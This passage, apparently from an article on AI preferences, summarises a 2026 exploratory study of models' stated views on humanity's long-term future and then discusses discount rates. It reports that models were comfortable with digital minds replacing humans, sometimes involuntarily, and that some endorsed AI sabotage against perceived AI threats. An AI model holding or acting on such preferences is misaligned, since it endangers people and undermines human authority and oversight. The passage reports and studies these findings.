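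The longest-range evidence comes from *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026), which asked models about AI strategy and humanity's long-term future rather than monetary rewards. The questions included how to run a leading AI company and how to allocate philanthropic funds. Models from different companies gave surprisingly similar answers. They were fairly comfortable with futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, in some cases even when the change isn't voluntary. They would generally accept humans handing decisions over to AI for large enough gains in welfare, but they mostly rejected bargains with rogue AIs. Some endorsed sabotage by AI systems to prevent a perceived threat from other AI. The models disagreed more about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and about how to enforce a pause in AI development.

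Gundlach calls the work exploratory. It took about two weeks, was designed to cost less than $20 to run, and used code written by language models. Gundlach has yet to test how robust the answers are, and they are only stated preferences.

The results don't give a discount rate either. If models applied even the low rate of 0.0016 per day to human welfare, a benefit in 100 years would count for less than 2 percent of the same benefit today, and large gains in the far future would rarely justify a sacrifice now. Models that accept such sacrifices may be using a much lower rate for welfare than for money, or they may not be considering the date at all. Asking the same questions with the gains arriving in 10, 100 and 1,000 years would help distinguish between these explanations.
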